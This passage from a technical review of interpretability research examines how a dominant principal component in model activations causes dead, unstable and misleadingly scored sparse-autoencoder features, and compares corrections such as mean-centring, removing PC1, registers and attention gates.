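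Training revives some of these features. In synthetic tests, those that lose the competition recover within about 200,000 steps, as the winning features shrink. Features with negative scores receive no gradient, so they recover only if the SAE's bias learns to subtract the mean, which happens slowly. After 2 million steps, the bias had covered about 90% of the distance to the mean at s = 20, but only 50 to 70% at s = 30 or more, where 75 to 90% of the features were still dead. AuxK, a common remedy that adds a loss to train dead features on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, did little at this severity because it also gives no gradient to features with negative scores.

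### A smaller problem in language models

These results are a weaker argument for changing how language models are trained than they first appear, because Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features for every language model in their suite. The models with the most severe dead-feature problems were mostly protein and vision models. The same SAE settings that left almost no dead features in GPT-2 left 72% dead in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

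They trained SAEs for three language models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, all with fewer than half a billion parameters. Larger models could have a larger s, and only 87 of the 454 pairs in the correlation came from language models. But almost no features are predicted to die from negative scores at s = 1, and GPT-2's s is below 1. So preventing a large mean would save few features in models like these.

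### Important features that change from run to run

A dominant PC1 causes a different problem, which does affect language models. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had coordinates, and up to 64 features could be active per token. They measured a feature's importance by how much the language model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run.

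In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in another run, whereas about 27 of 50 features chosen at random would not have recurred. One would expect the most important features to recur most often, since the model and data should determine them most strongly. Qwen-2.5-7B had the same result for its top 50. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, only six or seven of the top 50 did not recur.

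The reason is that a TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and a the size of a token's component along it. A single feature pointing along v can rebuild av exactly. So can two features with the directions

cos θ·v + sin θ·u and cos θ·v − sin θ·u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to v. If each has a strength of a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the parts along v add up to av. TopK limits how many features are active and puts no cost on their strength, so the loss is zero in both cases. The random starting point then decides which u and θ an SAE ends up with. If two runs choose perpendicular directions for u and an angle θ of 80 degrees, the cosine similarity between their features is cos²80°, or 0.03.

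The same example shows why these features seem so important. If we set one of the pair to zero, nothing cancels the other's component along u. The squared error is then a²/(4 cos²θ), or about 8.3a² at 80 degrees, whereas setting both to zero loses PC1 altogether but gives an error of only a². Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. In nine models, this alone caused 71 to 107% of the damage from removing whole features.

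The features that jointly rebuild PC1, called "tiles", numbered between 38 and 106 in each SAE, about 1% of its active features. Among the other features, more important ones were slightly more likely to recur, as one would expect. But researchers tracing how a model performs a task often start with the features that have the largest effects, and the tiles are among these.

Recurrence also depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan kept the same SAEs but left the first token out of the loss used for ranking, recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70%. Replacing a feature's positive values with other positive values, instead of with zero, raised it to 83%. But in Pythia-1.4B this second change gave only 27.5%, so a better ranking method doesn't always fix low recurrence.

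### Error hidden by explained variance

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the fraction of variance it explains. When PC1 holds most of the variance, this score mostly measures how well the SAE rebuilds PC1. Let p be the PC1 share. The unexplained fraction of the total variance is

total error = p × (error along PC1) + (1 − p) × (content error),

where content error is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dividing by (1 − p) gives

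content error ≈ total error × 1/(1 − p).

Content error is ten times the reported error when the PC1 share is 90%, and a hundred times when it is 99%. Delisle and Tan found that this approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in nine models, five of which are shown in the table.

| Model | Variance explained | Content error | Content error divided by total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
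| Pythia-1.4B | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |

The SAE for Qwen has the highest explained variance of the five but also the highest content error, because it fails to reconstruct a third of everything outside a single direction.

This makes explained variance a misleading way to test preventive training. If someone trained a version of Qwen-2.5-7B with no dominant direction, and an SAE reconstructed the rest of the activations with the same error as in the original model, explained variance would fall from 99.96% to about 67%.

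### Correcting the SAE instead of the model

Researchers studying a finished model can't change its training, but they can change the SAE or its input data. The simplest correction is mean-centring, which removes the shift w·μ by subtracting μ from the activations or, equivalently, starting the SAE's bias at μ. Simon and colleagues found that centring cut the share of features dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. Centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, where few features were dead without it.

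Centring does not remove variance concentrated in a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of SAE features were dead at the start of training even after centring. TopK can select only features that align with those few components. Something similar may happen in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan centred all their activations, yet only 36% of the features in a standard SAE for Qwen fired on more than about one token in 1,000. When they also removed the first principal component, the share was 53%.

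Whitening rescales the principal components so that all have about the same variance. It revived all the dead features in Evo1. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening cut content error by 39% but multiplied total error by 2.4, because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less accurately. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening made content error slightly worse.

Delisle and Tan recommend a more targeted correction. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. Each cell in the table gives the figure for a standard SAE, followed by the figure with PC1 removed.

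| Model | Recurrence, top 50 | Recurrence, all active features | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73.0% | 46.6% → 44.3% | 14.1% → 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% → 92.0% | 62.9% → 58.7% | 22.7% → 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 66.2% → 68.0% | 25.5% → 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% → 99.5% | 47.8% → 61.4% | 33.0% → 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% → 93.5% | 58.1% → 62.1% | 20.8% → 20.6% |

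In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features to represent PC1 on each extreme token. Removing PC1 frees these features for other content. In the models whose important features had been unusually unstable, removing it raised top-50 recurrence from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction also did 44% less damage to its predictions once PC1 was removed. In the other models, the damage fell by between 0.6% and 11%.

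The same correction helps crosscoders, which use one set of features to rebuild two sets of activations, such as those from two layers or two stages of training. In Pythia-1.4B, the correction raised recurrence among the 50 features that mattered most to the reconstruction from 3–4% to 83–93% and reduced content error by 21–31%.

Another option is to keep PC1 in the data and add a penalty on feature strength to the SAE's loss. If every feature direction has length 1, the penalty for rebuilding av is |a| with one aligned feature and |a|/cos θ with the pair described above, which is 5.8 times as large at 80 degrees. The penalty therefore favours the single aligned feature, a solution that can be the same in every run. In GPT-2, a penalty weight of 0.3 raised top-50 recurrence from 6.4% to 94.9%, while content error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. Older ReLU SAEs,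 which always include such a penalty, had top-50 recurrence of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested. The instability therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as on the activations.

The right strength for the penalty can be hard to find. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, which also limited the size of the gradients, the same weight of 0.3 left almost no features active. In Pythia-1.4B, a weight of 0.1 worked well, but a weight of 10 raised content error from 23% to 54%.

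Developers can also leave extreme tokens out of an SAE's training data, as they did for Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs released in 2026 for Qwen models. When Delisle and Tan tested its SAEs on all tokens at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the squared error outside PC1 was about 180 to 240 times the variance there. When they excluded the 0.8% of tokens with extreme lengths, content error was 21 to 25%. Such an SAE works well on ordinary tokens but can't be used on the ones left out of its training. Filtering can also raise content error on ordinary tokens, as it did from 28% to 34% in an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B.

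### What the corrections leave unsolved

Removing PC1 mostly improves recurrence among the features ranked most important. Across the whole dictionary, recurrence was between 44% and 68% with PC1 removed, and in several models it was slightly lower than before. About a third to a half of the features still depend on the random seed, so outliers can't be the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

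Removing PC1 had mixed effects on the usefulness of SAE features. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on 20 features at a time to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics, and removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They also changed five features at a time to make a model prefer "are" to "is", or the reverse. On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with features chosen from the standard top 50, but it worked 37.5% of the time with PC1 removed. On Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time either way.

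Scores for automatic explanations rose in GPT-2 but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One language model described each of the 100 most important features from examples, and another used the description to predict where the feature would fire. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average went from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2, from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. When the describing and predicting models swapped roles, GPT-2's gain shrank to 0.05. Scores for randomly chosen features changed by no more than about 0.03.

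Some of these gains are possible with an existing SAE, by leaving the features most aligned with PC1 (1 to 4% of the total) out of the importance ranking. Doing so raised top-50 recurrence to between 77.5% and 96%, and the test with "is" and "are" then worked 32% of the time on Pythia-1.4B. Retraining a language model to get the same gains is hard to justify.

The best remaining argument for prevention is that a model that never formed PC1 would not have this important direction left out of its decomposition. The corrections copy PC1 past the SAE without explaining it, and the model depends on it. Replacing each token's PC1 component with the average value raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Using the average for the token's position instead brought Llama's loss back to 2.60, so little about its PC1 is left to explain. Qwen's loss was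 still 4.44, so its PC1 carries information that position doesn't capture.

### Registers in a vision transformer

The closest work to a direct test of prevention is on vision transformers, which often store temporary information in background patches, whose vectors become very long. Registers are extra tokens, with no image content, that can hold this information instead. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs on the patch tokens of DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, with and without registers. One version had registers from the start of training. In the other versions with registers, they left the weights unchanged and redirected the output of a few neurons into an added register whenever the model ran.

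| Version | PC1 share | Total error | Content error | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| No registers, PC1 removed before SAE training | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Register added later, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Register added later, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
| Registers from the start of training | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

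Registers cut the PC1 share from 96% to about 4%, whether or not the model had trained with them. Total error and content error became almost equal, so the usual score was no longer misleading. However, the SAEs' content error rose from 34% to 43–44%, and the share of their features that recurred fell by about half.

These results don't establish that registers make a model harder to decompose. Content error is measured as a fraction of the variance outside PC1, and the long patches contribute to that variance in the model without registers. If the SAE can easily reconstruct their contribution, removing them raises the fraction even when the SAE does equally well on every other patch. The recurrence figures are also ambiguous. With registers, fewer of the features' best matches in another run reached a cosine similarity of 0.7, but the median similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.47 or 0.48.

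The experiment was also small. The SAEs were trained on 512 images, or about 131,000 patches if each image provides a 16-by-16 grid, compared with 5 million tokens for the language models. Delisle and Tan did not report whether the most important features became more stable. In language models, removing PC1 had helped those features most.

Registers also differ from most preventive methods in this literature, such as gates and softmax-1, which are meant to stop extreme values from forming anywhere. Registers move these values to another token, and that token was left out of the SAEs' data in this test. The closest equivalent in a language model is to leave the first token out of the SAE's data, which needs no change to the model's training.

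### Scores that barely distinguish trained from random models

Any comparison between ordinary and outlier-free models needs a measure of how interpretable their features are, and the most common one has a serious weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then use the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the feature fired.

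In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual vector with fresh random noise, and the trained model's scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests that models with random weights do so well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time it appears. An SAE can learn a feature that fires on that word. "Fires on this word" is then an accurate explanation that is easy to check, even though the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

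Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models do differ in how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, features activated on only one or a few tokens in every layer.

Explained variance can also be misleading in such comparisons. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of about 93% after training but only 4 to 5% in untrained copies. This gives the trained model an unfair advantage in explained variance, and an ordinary model would have the same kind of advantage over one trained without outliers.

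### The missing comparison in language models

No published study seems to have trained SAEs or traced circuits (sets of model components that together perform some task) on matched language models with and without gates, Muon or softmax-1. Qwen-Scope does not provide this comparison, because its SAEs avoid the outlier problem by filtering tokens. The claim that preventing outliers makes language models easier to decompose is therefore still a prediction.

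Researchers could use existing models to test whether models without outliers are easier to decompose. Qiu and colleagues released language models of about 1 billion parameters with either no gate, one gate per head or elementwise gates. Park and colleagues released models of 1.4 billion parameters, some trained with Adam and others with Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. For each model, researchers could train several SAEs with different seeds, using the same text and layers throughout. All the SAEs should be trained on mean-centred activations, since centring adds almost no compute, and half should also have PC1 removed from their training activations.

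The informative comparison is between the ordinary model with a corrected SAE and the outlier-free model. If the two do equally well, correcting the SAE gives researchers the same benefit as preventing outliers. If the outlier-free model does better, that would show that outliers also affect the rest of the activations, and that removing one direction afterwards is not enough.

Explained variance would favour the model with outliers, so the comparison should use error on ordinary tokens and the damage to each model's own predictions. In an outlier-free model, PC1 may be ordinary content worth keeping, so that model's SAEs should also be tested with nothing removed. Measuring recurrence across the whole dictionary would show whether preventing outliers helps where the corrections did not. Higher explanation scores would mean little unless features also fired on a wider range of tokens than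 in a random copy of the same model.

Comparing the gated models would also show whether the type of gate matters. But they differ in loss as well as in outliers, and a model with lower loss may simply have more features to find. The two models from Park and colleagues differ in optimiser, normalisation and embeddings, so a difference in how easily they decompose would show only that the combined changes have an effect.

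### What gates cost in circuit analysis

Preventive methods can also make a model harder to analyse. In a standard transformer, an attention head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the residual stream of token i. Here xⱼ is the normalised residual stream of token j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, W_V produces the values and W_O maps them back to the stream. The attention weights decide which tokens the head reads. What it does with the information depends only on the product W_O W_V, which is the same for every token in every text. Researchers can compute this matrix once and study which directions it reads and which it writes.

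With an elementwise gate, the sum becomes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O diag(gᵢ) W_V xⱼ,

where diag(gᵢ) is a diagonal matrix of the gate values for token i. The map from input to output now varies by token. Imagine a head with two coordinates, one that copies a person's name and another that carries whether a noun is plural. With gate values of (1, 0) the head copies names, and with (0, 1) it passes on plurals. No single matrix describes what this head does.

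The analysis is harder but not hopeless. The gated map is a sum of fixed pieces,

W_O diag(g) W_V = Σ_c g_c o_c v_cᵀ,

where o_c is column c of W_O and v_c is row c of W_V. A head with 128 coordinates amounts to 128 very small heads, each of which reads one fixed direction and writes another. They share an attention pattern, but each has its own gate. Researchers could study these pieces once, but they would also have to explain when each gate opens.

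The gates also give the head's coordinates a special role. Without a gate, we can replace W_V by MW_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M, and the head computes the same thing. This no longer works with elementwise gates, because they act on each coordinate separately. A method that removes special coordinates from the residual stream therefore creates new ones inside the attention heads. This could be an advantage if those coordinates have clear meanings, as some individual neurons do.

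A gate with one number per head has almost none of these problems. It turns the map into gᵢW_O W_V, which reads and writes the same directions for every token and varies only in strength. One can also treat gᵢ as part of the attention weights, which then sum to gᵢ instead of 1. Softmax-1 similarly lets the weights sum to less than 1 and leaves W_O W_V unchanged. In both cases, a head that does nothing is easier to recognise because its total weight is close to zero. In an ordinary model, the same head would seem to attend strongly to the first token.

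For interpretability, a single gate per head looks like a better choice than elementwise gates. In Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, it did almost as well on sinks, largest activations and perplexity. Kim and colleagues found that elementwise gates weaken sink directions more selectively, but to compare them with a single gate, they averaged the gates of a model trained with elementwise ones. A model trained with a single gate per head could behave differently.

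GatedNorm is probably harder to work with, since it affects every layer that takes the normalised stream as input. RMSNorm divides a token's whole vector by one number, so a feature keeps its direction after normalisation once we merge the learned scales into the next weight matrix W. GatedNorm also multiplies each dimension by its own gate, which varies by token. This turns W into W·diag(g), so the same feature can reach the next layer with a different direction on each token.

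Changing the optimiser adds nothing to the finished model, so OrthoAdam and Muon avoid this drawback. But a new optimiser doesn't help SAEs if it only rotates the large direction off the coordinate axes.
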